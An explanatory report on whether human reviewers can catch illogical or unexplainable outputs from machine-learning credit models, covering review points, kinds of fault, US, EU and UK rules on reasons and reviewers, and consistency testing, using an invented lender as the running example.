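# Human review of machine-learning credit decisions: can people catch illogical or unexplainable outputs?

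## What a credit model produces and where people review it

A lender has to judge whether someone applying for a credit card or loan will pay the money back. FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), a chapter in the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for its bank examiners, defines underwriting as the process by which a lender decides whether an applicant is creditworthy and should receive a loan. Loan officers once did this by reading the applicant's file. Lenders later turned to statistical scoring for much of this work in consumer lending, and many now use machine-learning models, which find patterns in past borrowers' records without anyone writing the rules by hand.

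A credit model can be accurate overall and still produce an output that makes no sense or that nobody at the lender can explain. The usual safeguard is a person who can review the decision and change it. The safeguard's usefulness depends on what information the reviewer has and how many applications they can review.

The running example is an invented lender that receives 1,000,000 applications a year and refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 8%. All figures about this lender and its customers are invented.

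### One application from start to finish

Suppose Nadia applies to the invented lender for a credit card. She fills in a form about her income, job and housing, and the lender requests her record from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories from many lenders. Software turns this information into inputs, such as the number of months since her last late payment or her card balances as a share of her card limits. Another chapter of the manual, FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, with text from March 2007), lists common inputs, including past repayment, current debts, and time at the present address and with the current employer.

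The model takes the inputs and returns a default probability, an estimate of the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Nadia's is 11% (invented). If the model is sound, about 11 of every 100 applicants with that probability will fail to repay. The model's builders decide beforehand what counts as failure. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) used data in which it meant falling more than 90 days behind within 24 months. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), counted one missed payment within 12 months. People need to know which definition each model uses before they can compare two models' probabilities.

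The lender then applies a cut-off, the default probability above which it refuses an application. (Many lenders use scores on which a high number means low risk, so their cut-off is a minimum.) Managers set the cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. In its consultation draft *Credit Card Business* (2026), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority expects banks to control who may approve or revise the cut-off and to document the reasons. Nadia's refusal resulted from both the model's 11% estimate and the 8% cut-off that managers chose.

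The lender refuses Nadia and must give her the principal reasons, meaning the specific main reasons for the refusal. The 11% figure does not include them, so a second procedure has to work them out. It commonly does this by computing an attribution for each input, which is a number for how much that input contributed to the output relative to a chosen comparison, such as the average applicant. Nadia's letter cites heavy use of her card limits. Because the reasons and the refusal come from different calculations, one can be right while the other is wrong.

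### Why a scorecard is readable and a newer model is not

With the older kind of model, the second procedure involves little more than reading. A scorecard is a table that assigns points for each fact about the applicant and adds them up to give the score. Bücker and colleagues print a full scorecard, which they built from FICO, the US scoring company's, released data on 10,459 home-equity credit lines. It has 16 variables, and everyone starts with 385 points. An applicant gains 5 points if more than 95.4% of her accounts have never had a late payment, and loses 24 if the share is 58.4% or lower.

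One formula, which follows from the scale they chose, turns the score into odds of repaying:

odds = 50 × 2^((score − 500) / 20)

A score of 500 therefore means 50 repayers for each defaulter, and every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. The invented lender's 8% cut-off means 92 repayers for every 8 defaulters, or odds of 11.5, which is about 458 points on this scale. The 29-point difference between the good payment record and the bad one multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever else is in the file, and a loan officer could do the whole calculation by hand.

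Oddities are just as easy to see in the same table. An applicant with 12 or 13 revolving accounts (such as credit cards) that carry a balance loses 25 points, but an applicant with 14 or more loses only 9. Each of these bands covers about 1% of the people in the data, so the difference may well be chance, but a reviewer can still point to the line and ask the builders about it.

The same researchers tested several alternatives, including XGBoost, a popular program that builds many small decision trees one after another, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions (is card use above 60%? is the job less than a year old?) that ends in a number. Their tuned version had 1,515 trees, with at most five questions on the way to any end point. Each tree can therefore have up to 32 end points, so the model may hold up to 48,480 separate numbers.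 To score an applicant, the software adds up one number from each tree.

Even if the lender gave the reviewer the entire model, reading it would not help them understand its outputs. Card use may appear in hundreds of the trees, at different thresholds and after different earlier tests, so it isn't worth a fixed number of points. Its effect on the default probability depends on the rest of the file. Likewise, an extra £5,000 of income may lower one applicant's default probability and raise another's, unless the builders impose monotonicity, the rule that changing one input in a given direction, with the others fixed, never moves the estimated risk the wrong way.

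A neural network is hard to interpret for a related reason. Its first layer multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function to the sums. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output. After the first layer, the weights therefore apply to mixtures of the original inputs, and no single weight corresponds to income or to late payments.

de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, write that even a model's own developers may struggle to explain how it arrived at a specific decision. They cite a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 75% of UK financial firms already used AI, and 46% of those reported only a partial understanding of the technology. Where a vendor supplies the model, secrecy can come on top. The FDIC notes that vendors are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas, and that the bank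 then typically gets validation reports from independent parties instead.

### Where a person can step in

The invented lender could have a person review at five points along Nadia's path. Four of these (referral, sign-off, appeal and sampling) are case review, in which a person checks the decision on one applicant. The fifth is model review, in which specialists check the model as a whole, before or during use.

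| Point of review | When it happens | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | Before the decision, for selected files | The file, the default probability and the ground for referral | The decision on that file |
| Sign-off | Before any decision takes effect | The model's recommendation, with whatever explanation comes with it | The decision on that file; in some designs, whether the lender goes on using the model |
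| Appeal | After a refusal, when the applicant asks | The file, the principal reasons and the applicant's new evidence | The refusal, and any wrong data behind it |
| Sampling | After the decision, for a selection of files | The file as it stood on the day | Nothing at first; the reviewer can have the case reopened or report a pattern |
| Model review | Before launch and at intervals | Design documents, test results and outcomes for large groups | The model itself, or the limits on its use |

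When a case reviewer reverses the model's decision, it is called an override. The HKMA draft follows the industry in calling it a high-side override when the reviewer refuses an applicant the scoring system would approve, and a low-side override when the reviewer approves an applicant the system would reject. If the scoring system works, the FDIC expects considerable caution with overrides, because a high volume of them amounts to having no cut-off. That advice assumes the system predicts losses well for the people it scores, but reviewers are there partly to question whether it does.

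A lender that refers files to reviewers needs a rule for picking them. According to the FDIC, some banks give an additional judgmental review to every applicant whose score falls within a set band. The invented lender might refer everyone between 7% and 9% (invented). No reviewer would then see the file of Nadia, who is at 11%, even if half of her bureau record belonged to somebody else. Another rule refers the most uncertain predictions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines a design in which a yellow flag marks such cases for a human lender, who then agrees with the model or overrides it. In its most troubling case, the model rates the applicant as low risk but the lender refuses the loan anyway. If such refusals correlate with race or sex, the flag leaves some groups worse off than the model alone would have.

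Sign-off gives one person much more authority. For bank loans, *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) recommends that a loan officer or risk manager review each recommendation and consider exceptional circumstances, such as a recent job change. The same person can pause the system if they discover systematic bias. The information reviewers receive varies. *CredWise* (2026) describes a system that leaves the lending decision to a human and gives that person the default probability, an explanation of the model's output and evidence from the lender's policies. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) suggests showing the officer similar past applicants, while a refused applicant needs to know what to change and an executive wants to know how the model behaves overall. At the invented lender, full sign-off would mean reviewing 4,000 files on each of 250 working days.

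An appeal starts with the applicant, who may know something nobody else in the process does, such as that a debt on her record is not hers. *Look before you leap*, an article from the CCTA, a British trade body for lenders, notes that UK data protection law requires a clear route to human intervention and challenge. But only people who suspect a mistake will appeal, and nobody appeals against a loan they got. Some lenders review applications a second time on their own initiative. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that if this second review is subjective and lacks consistent guidelines, it may lead to unlawful differences in how applicants are treated.

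Sampling happens too late to spare Nadia the refusal letter, but it can cover approvals and refusals that nobody questioned. Model reviewers check the model's design and data, then compare its forecasts with what borrowers later did. The FDIC wants these reviewers to be as independent of the model's builders as practicable. Because they don't review individual applications, they will not notice that a card limit is missing from Nadia's file. They may notice that the model overstates risk for a whole class of applicants, which no case reviewer could tell from one file.

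### Four faults that look alike from outside

Even an excellent model can wrongly refuse credit if its input data is wrong. Suppose Nadia owes £1,900 on a card with a £10,000 limit, so she uses 19% of it, but her card company has never reported the limit to the bureau. The FDIC explains that the scoring model might then substitute the highest balance she ever ran up. Hers was £2,000, so she appears to use 95% of her limit and is refused. Her refusal letter cites heavy use of her card limits. In this case that is a faithful explanation, meaning that it correctly describes what the model did, whether or not what it did was sensible. The letter is also her best chance of discovering the error, because she knows her limit.

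**Faulty decision logic.** In an example Belton and colleagues built for an experiment, an applicant earned £180,000 and used 11% of the available credit, but the decision tree used only debt-collection accounts from the past 24 months and rejected the application. All the data were correct. The researchers point out that participants could check for a data error by comparing the explanation with the applicant's profile, but had to rely on their own judgement to assess the logic. Judgements differ, and a cautious underwriter might refuse that applicant too. A lender can reduce this disagreement by writing down rules for how credit risk should respond to the facts. An output, or a set of outputs, that breaks one of these rules is a logical inconsistency, and a person or a program can test for it.

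**A sensible decision with a wrong explanation.** Another applicant, Omar, has heavy card debts, and the lender is right to refuse him. But the lender's letter attributes the refusal to his short time in his job. He stays in the job for two years and applies again with the same debts, and the lender refuses him again. This can happen even when nobody is careless, because some attributions for complex models depend on the order in which the method adds the inputs, as Bücker and colleagues show. A reviewer who checks only whether the refusal was reasonable will miss the wrong explanation.

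**An ordinary prediction error.** In this invented example, the lender approves a borrower with a predicted default probability of 5%. The data are right and the model is sound, but a year later she loses her job and stops paying. The prediction was still logical, because 5% means that about five in every 100 such borrowers will default, and no reviewer could have known she would be one of them. A fault would show up in the default rate across many borrowers. To use the FDIC's example, if a bank's chart classes one in 20 borrowers at a given score as bad but the bank finds five in 20, the scores need recalibrating, which is a job for model review.

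Prediction errors among refusals are harder to count because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Model builders fill this gap with assumptions. Many refused applicants must be people who would have repaid. In Nadia's invented example, even if an 11% chance of default had been correct, 89 of every 100 applicants like her would have repaid, and the lender's policy is to refuse them all. A reviewer who treats each of these refusals as a mistake is disagreeing with the cut-off rather than the prediction.

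### Two questions about the reviewer

Human review works only if people can both recognize a faulty output and look at enough cases.

Measuring how well a reviewer catches wrong decisions requires two rates. The detection rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer challenges, and the false-challenge rate is the share of correct decisions that the same reviewer challenges. Both are needed because someone who challenges every file has a perfect detection rate without distinguishing wrong decisions from correct ones. The more familiar worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which lets wrong decisions through. Lenders have no list of the wrong decisions in live lending, so to measure detection they have to plant seeded cases, files with a known fault, among the ordinary ones.

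The second question is a matter of arithmetic, shown here with invented figures. Suppose bad data or faulty logic makes 2% of the lender's 1,000,000 decisions wrong, or 20,000 in total. Reviewers check 50,000 files at random, with a detection rate of 60% and a false-challenge rate of 5%. About 1,000 of those files will contain wrong decisions. The reviewers will challenge about 600 of these, along with about 2,450 correct decisions. Even if they caught every fault in the files they checked, about 19,000 wrong decisions would still stand.

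## What laws and supervisors require of reasons and reviewers

Rules on automated credit decisions may require a lender to give a refused applicant reasons, provide a person who can reconsider the decision, or manage the risks of the model itself. Each duty helps with different faults. Reasons and a reviewer could get Nadia's missing card limit corrected, but a fault that affects a whole class of applicants calls for managing the model itself.

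US federal credit law has detailed rules on the reasons lenders must give applicants, but it gives applicants no general right to a human reviewer. US supervisors' guidance on models is not binding. The European Union and the United Kingdom, by contrast, give applicants a right to human intervention.

### Reasons under US law

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The rules cover businesses that regularly extend credit, including those that aren't banks. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender can't simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant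 fell short of a qualifying score.

Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system must take its reasons from factors the system actually scored, and it can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. It doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. In one of the commentary's examples, the lender must disclose the age of the applicant's car if that was an actual reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. A lender can therefore comply while giving a reason that makes no sense, as long as that reason actually contributed to the refusal.

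The commentary also covers lenders that combine a model with human judgement:

- If the model refuses the applicant outright, the reasons must come from the factors it scored.
- If the applicant passes the model and a person then refuses them, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed.
- If the score falls in a grey band and a person refuses the applicant after a further assessment, the reasons must come from both.

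Suppose a reviewer at the hypothetical lender refuses an applicant whose default probability is 7.5%, which is inside the referral band. The reviewer needs to record their own reasons, because attributions for the model's output can't explain the whole decision.

Regulation B lets a lender use age as a predictive factor in a statistically sound scoring system, but the system can't count an applicant's age against them if they are 62 or older. This rule fixes the direction in which an input may move the estimated risk, much as a monotonicity rule does.

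Nadia can also dispute her credit record as incomplete under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the credit bureau must then investigate. But neither that Act nor Regulation B requires the lender to have a person reconsider its refusal.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, amended it in April 2026, effective 21 July. The CFPB's summary and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's list of core changes cover the same three subjects: disparate impact, discouragement of applicants, and special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for groups with particular needs. Neither list includes the duty to state reasons.

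The amended regulation no longer recognizes disparate impact as a basis for liability, and this change affects model review. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral does disproportionate harm to a protected group. Better Markets (2026), a US nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that testing for disparate impact is often the only way to detect a model that discriminates through stand-ins for race. It cites a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 between the Massachusetts attorney general and Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. Earnest's model used the default rates of applicants' colleges, which penalized graduates of historically Black institutions, including some with strong credit scores. A case reviewer looking at one of these applications might have seen only correct data and an ordinary refusal.

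The CFPB's guidance on giving reasons for credit decisions has changed more than the duty to give them. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against choosing the nearest item on a sample form when that item was not the actual reason. Better Markets reports that the CFPB has since rescinded the 2023 guidance; the status of the 2022 circular is less clear. Both circulars interpreted an existing duty, so lenders must still give specific reasons without them, but they have lost official guidance on how that duty applies to machine learning.

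Better Markets wants lenders to show, before deploying a system, that it can generate specific, accurate and individualized reasons. It says the CFPB's supervisory findings from winter 2025 show that banks' AI scoring models produced refusals the banks could not explain as the law requires. The proposal would put the burden of proof on the lender. At present, a refused applicant may be the first to notice a bad reason. The proposal's effect would depend on how the lender proved accuracy, since a specific reason can still be wrong, as Omar's was.

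### US guidance on managing the model

On 17 April 2026 three US bank supervisors (the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC) replaced the model-risk guidance in use since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, supersedes SR 11-7. The OCC, which supervises national banks, issued the guidance to them through Bulletin 2026-13.

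The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It covers ordinary statistical models and most machine-learning credit models. It excludes generative AI, agentic AI (which carries out tasks with some independence), and fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them. The guidance would cover the model that estimated Nadia's default probability, but the instruction to refuse anyone above 8% probably wouldn't count as a model by itself.

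The guidance divides validation into three parts. Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the outputs with what later happened, and ongoing monitoring checks for deterioration as customers or markets change. Illogical outputs fall mainly under conceptual soundness. Where a model's theoretical construction is hard to evaluate, the Federal Reserve suggests that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if the bank applies suitable controls, such as limits on the model's use.

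The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by model reviewers who have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to get the model changed. It sets out no comparable qualities for the employee who checks one applicant's file, and it doesn't mention overrides.

Under the older guidance, SR 11-7, supervisors expected banks to track overrides and analyse how they performed. They treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model might need rebuilding. According to PwC (2026), the agencies replaced the detailed expectations on override analysis and back-testing with a general one about ongoing monitoring. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also rescinds the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, which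 had dealt with overrides. PwC does not list the FDIC's examination manual, which cautions about high override volumes, among the rescissions. Banks can still track overrides and have good reason to, but the main guidance no longer calls for it.

None of this guidance is enforceable, and the agencies state that they will not criticize a bank for failing to comply with it. They can still act if poor management of model risk, such as never validating a credit model, leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

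The OCC (2026) presented the revision as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and promote risk-based examination. It adds that a practice that works at one bank may be inappropriate at another with different risks. The OCC says the revision excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and evolving rapidly. The agencies plan to request information on how banks use AI.

Better Markets argues that by excluding generative and agentic AI, the agencies have exempted the systems that need guidance most, since SR 11-7 had identified novelty, rapid change and complexity as factors that increase model risk. It would bring these systems back into scope and adapt the expectations to suit them. The agencies say that a bank's existing governance should determine the controls for whatever the guidance leaves out.

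The exclusion matters less than the lack of enforceability for the credit models in this report's running example, because the April guidance still covers tree-based models and conventional neural networks. The exclusion would matter more if the invented lender used a language model to summarize files for its reviewers or draft refusal letters. A mistake in a summary could mislead the reviewer even when the credit model was sound, and the guidance would not cover the language model.

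### What OCC examiners look for in human oversight

Quartz (2026), relaying a Reuters report, wrote that by June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine bank examination. Examiners asked how banks structured human review, but the agencies had not mandated specific practices.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of artificial intelligence. Its title uses "Super Intelligence", US federal agencies' current term for the technology. For higher-consequence uses, examiners may consider whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds expertise and capacity, and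 notes that high-volume approvals may undermine oversight.

Suppose 40 reviewers at the invented lender had to sign off all 4,000 files a day. Each would have 100 files and, in an eight-hour day, less than five minutes per file. Even with complete authority to overturn the model, they might have no time to find out when they should. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of “Super Intelligence”*, an article in the National Law Review, makes a similar point about approval that amounts to little more than clicking a button.

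The framework distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves an output or action before it takes effect, and a human on the loop, who monitors an independently operating system and can step in. Sign-off and referral are examples of the first. Sampling fits neither very well, because it comes after the decision.

Examiners may also sort uses of AI into four tiers by factors such as the consequences of a decision, how easily the bank can reverse it, and how much autonomy the system has. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the most critical tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the next. When choosing a tier, examiners may also consider explainability, meaning whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal obligations such as adverse action notices, the US name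 for letters like Nadia's.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It mainly addresses generative and agentic AI. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out that the framework does not target the traditional models that earlier guidance covers. This leaves a gap for a lender like the invented one. The April guidance covers its tree-based model but contains no test for case reviewers, and the OCC's test for human overseers is in a framework written mainly for other systems.

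An examiner might well ask the same questions about the older kind of model. The OCC says it judges an application of technology by its risks and consequences rather than by how sophisticated the technology is, and a wrongful refusal harms Nadia just as much whichever kind of model produced it. State supervisors also have a risk-based framework, which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued in September 2026, according to Steptoe.

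### The European Union's right to a human reviewer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatic refusal of an online credit application is an example given in the regulation's preamble. A lender may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if a law authorizes it. In the first two cases, the lender must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles the applicant to meaningful information about the logic involved.

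A lender might try to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their guidelines on automated decisions. They expect human oversight to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In its *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21) of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. Under that view, an applicant could be unable to get an explanation from either company, because the bureau would not count as the decision-maker and the lender would not know the logic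 behind the score. The ruling doesn't settle how much a lender's own reviewer must do, but it does mean that naming a person as the final decision-maker is weak evidence that a person decided.

A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) of February 2025, dealt with explanations. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated the customer's finances as inadequate. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

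A company might comply by telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. The invented lender could tell Nadia that it would have approved her if she had used 40% of her card limits instead of 95% (invented figures). If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The ruling goes further than Regulation B, which doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor affected the applicant. Both require the explanation to match what the system did.

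The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive widens the right to a human reviewer. It applies from 20 November 2026, through national law, and covers most consumer credit up to €100,000. Under Article 18, the right arises whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having a person make the final decision. The applicant can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, express their view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. This would be the most useful of the European rights for Nadia, because she could show the reviewer her real card limit. But it helps only people who ask, and the article sets no minimum for how thorough the review must be.

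The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing the reviewer's job. It classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do the following, as appropriate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
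- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Providers of these systems have other duties, including risk management and testing. A lender that builds its own model has both sets of duties. The EU has postponed these obligations for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

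Article 14 mainly regulates how the system is designed. A screen that displays the model's limitations and has a working override button may enable a reviewer to catch a bad output. To find out whether reviewers do catch bad outputs, a provider would have to study the reviewers as well as the screen.

### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's finances, so it covers estimating a borrower's probability of default from such data.

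UK law now generally permits significant automated decisions, with tighter restrictions when they use sensitive data such as health records. The lender must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An automatic refusal like Nadia's would trigger these safeguards. A refusal by a reviewer in the 7% to 9% band would trigger them only if the reviewer's involvement was not meaningful. The lender therefore has an incentive to call its reviewers' work meaningful. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

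The third duty, managing the model, comes from a different UK authority, the Prudential Regulation Authority. Its principles on model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Many other lenders are not subject to them.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published sound practices on AI in October 2026. The Board cannot bind lenders, so the practices take effect only where national authorities or firms choose to adopt them.

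### No minimum standard for what reviewers catch

The national and EU rules differ in who must comply and when, but all of them describe adequate review in words.

| Rule | Main duty | Who it applies to | From | What counts as adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | Reasons | Creditors | 1970s; latest amendments July 2026 | Specific, principal and actual reasons |
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 (US) | Model management, as guidance only | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | April 2026 | Effective challenge by qualified experts |
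| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 (US) | None for banks | OCC examiners | November 2026 | Overseers with information, authority and practical ability to intervene |
| GDPR (EU) | Reasons and a reviewer | Lenders, and bureaus whose scores lenders draw on strongly | May 2018 | Meaningful information; human intervention |
| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | Reasons and a reviewer | Consumer lenders, through national law | November 2026 | A clear explanation, and a review on request |
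| AI Act (EU) | A reviewer and model management | Providers and users of credit-scoring systems | December 2027 | Overseers able to understand and override the system |
| 2025 Act (UK) | Information and a reviewer | Organizations making significant automated decisions | February 2026 | Meaningful human involvement |

None of these rules sets a minimum detection rate, a maximum false-challenge rate, the share of decisions a lender must review, or the number of files one person may handle in a day. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it, but it has no equivalent requirement for the accuracy of the person overseeing the system.

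There are good reasons not to set a single minimum detection rate in law. The rate depends on which faults the lender plants in its test files. Reviewers who catch 90% of missing card limits might catch very few wrong explanations, so a lender could meet the minimum by planting only easy faults. Any minimum would also need a matching limit on how often reviewers challenge files that have no fault.

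But a lender can satisfy these descriptions on paper without measuring, or knowing, how well its reviewers catch wrong decisions. Suppose two teams at the invented lender have the same training, authority and time per file, but one catches 60% of wrong decisions and the other 10% (invented figures). The rules would not require the lender to find out which team catches more.

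## Testing a model's outputs for logical consistency

A lender has to define what makes a decision illogical before it can measure how many illogical decisions its reviewers catch. Many inconsistencies appear only when someone compares two outputs, because a default probability of, say, 8.9% is rarely absurd by itself.

### Two files that each look reasonable

Ben and Carla apply to the invented lender on the same day, and their files are identical except for income. Ben earns £40,000, and the model estimates his probability of default at 7.4%. Carla earns £52,000, and the model estimates hers at 8.9%. The lender approves Ben and refuses Carla (all figures are invented). If a higher income should never raise the estimated risk, at least one of these estimates is wrong.

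A reviewer who opened only Carla's file would see a moderate income, some card debt and eight months in her current job. An estimate of 8.9% for her would look reasonable, and so would 7.4% for Ben. Even with both files open, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the model overstates Carla's risk, understates Ben's, or does both.

Reviewers can't find such faults by comparing files. A set of 20,000 files contains about 200 million pairs. Checking one pair per second without stopping would take a person more than six years, and hardly any of the pairs would differ in only one input. Software can avoid this search by copying Ben's file, changing the income to £52,000 and scoring the copy.

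### Four rules as formulas

In these formulas, p is the default probability and r stands for all the inputs that stay the same.

The simplest rule is monotonicity in one input. For income, it is:

p(income = b, r) ≤ p(income = a, r) whenever b > a

Ben and Carla's results break this rule. For an input that should raise risk, such as the number of missed payments, the inequality is reversed. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, distinguish this "all else equal" rule from a much stricter one that applies to any two people, whatever else differs. A sensible credit model should break the stricter rule, because some high earners also have very high debts.

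Other rules compare related inputs. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, give a definition that covers recent and old missed payments. If m is the number of missed payments in the past two years and n is the number before that, then:

p(m + 1, n, r) ≥ p(m, n + 1, r) whenever m = n

In other words, one more recent missed payment must raise the risk at least as much as one more old one. The rule requires m = n because each further missed payment tends to matter less, so a fifth recent one might reasonably add less risk than a first old one. For severity, Chen and Ye drop this condition, so a payment more than 90 days late should count for more than one that is 30 to 59 days late, however many of each the applicant already has. Their earlier paper, *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022), applies the timing rule to credit inquiries, which are records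 of lenders checking someone's credit history.

A stability rule limits the effect of changes that shouldn't matter:

|p(t(x)) − p(x)| ≤ ε

Here x is the file, t is a trivial change to it, and ε is the tolerance. Listing the same accounts in a different order should not change the output, so its tolerance is zero. Adding £1 to income may need a small tolerance, because a tree-based model changes its output in steps and the extra pound might cross a threshold. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) explains that the approach suits programs whose individual outputs nobody can verify, because it checks the relation between outputs. Credit models are such programs, since nobody knows Carla's true chance of default.

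The last rule requires like treatment of like cases:

|p(x) − p(z)| ≤ L × d(x, z)

The distance d measures how much applicants x and z differ in ways that bear on repayment, and L is the most their default probabilities may differ per unit of distance. If two files differ only in the applicant's surname, d is zero and the probabilities must be equal. Most other distances are matters of opinion, such as whether an extra year in a job is as large a difference as an extra £5,000 of income. The rule has to apply to the default probability rather than the final decision, because any cut-off will separate some people who are almost identical.

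### Running the test

The invented lender could test its income rule in five steps:

1. Model reviewers write down the input, the direction, the range and the tolerance. In this case, raising income by up to £20,000 must not raise the default probability by more than 0.1 percentage points.
2. Software draws 20,000 real files and makes ten copies of each, adding £2,000 to the income in the first copy, £4,000 in the second, and so on.
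3. The same version of the model scores the originals and the copies.
4. The software records each violation, its size, and whether the change took the applicant across the cut-off. It compares each copy with the one before it as well as with the original. Otherwise it would miss a default probability that fell from 7.4% to 6% and then rose to 7%.
5. The software groups the violations by the kind of applicant they affect.

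This takes 220,000 scores instead of 200 million comparisons. Biecek, Chlebus and colleagues (2021) reported in *Enabling Machine Learning Algorithms for Credit Scoring* that one of their tree-based models scored up to 1,000 applicants in about a hundredth of a second. At that speed, the scoring would take a little over two seconds.

Suppose the test gives these results (invented):

| Time in current job | Files tested | Files with a violation | Largest wrong-way rise | Files that crossed the cut-off |
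|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 3,000 | 480 | 1.9 points | 70 |
| One year or more | 17,000 | 120 | 0.3 points | 2 |

Once grouped, the 600 odd files can probably be traced to one main fault in how the model treats income for people who have recently changed jobs. Model reviewers can then check the training data for that group, where they might find very few high earners, several of whom happened to default.

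The 72 files that crossed the cut-off belong to approved applicants, like Ben, whom the lender would have refused if they had earned more. To find applicants like Carla, the software has to run the test in reverse, lowering the incomes of people the lender refused and checking whether any would then pass.

A random sample of files can miss a fault that affects a small group. Sharma and Wehrheim therefore search for violations directly. They train a simple decision tree to imitate the model, then use a logic solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to look for pairs of inputs for which the tree breaks the rule. They check each pair on the real model and, if the model breaks the rule on none of them, retrain the tree on the model's actual outputs. In tests on 90 models, this method could find violations more effectively and efficiently than the random methods they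 compared it with. Even if the solver finds no violations in the tree, the real model may still break the rule.

They also show why a good fit to past data isn't enough. In their example of five past loan decisions, people with longer job contracts never did worse. A small decision tree reproduces all five decisions. But for someone with an income of 30,000 and no children, it recommends a high loan if the contract length is 9 and only a medium one if it is 10. None of the five past cases was close enough to that person to expose the fault.

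### Models built to obey the rules

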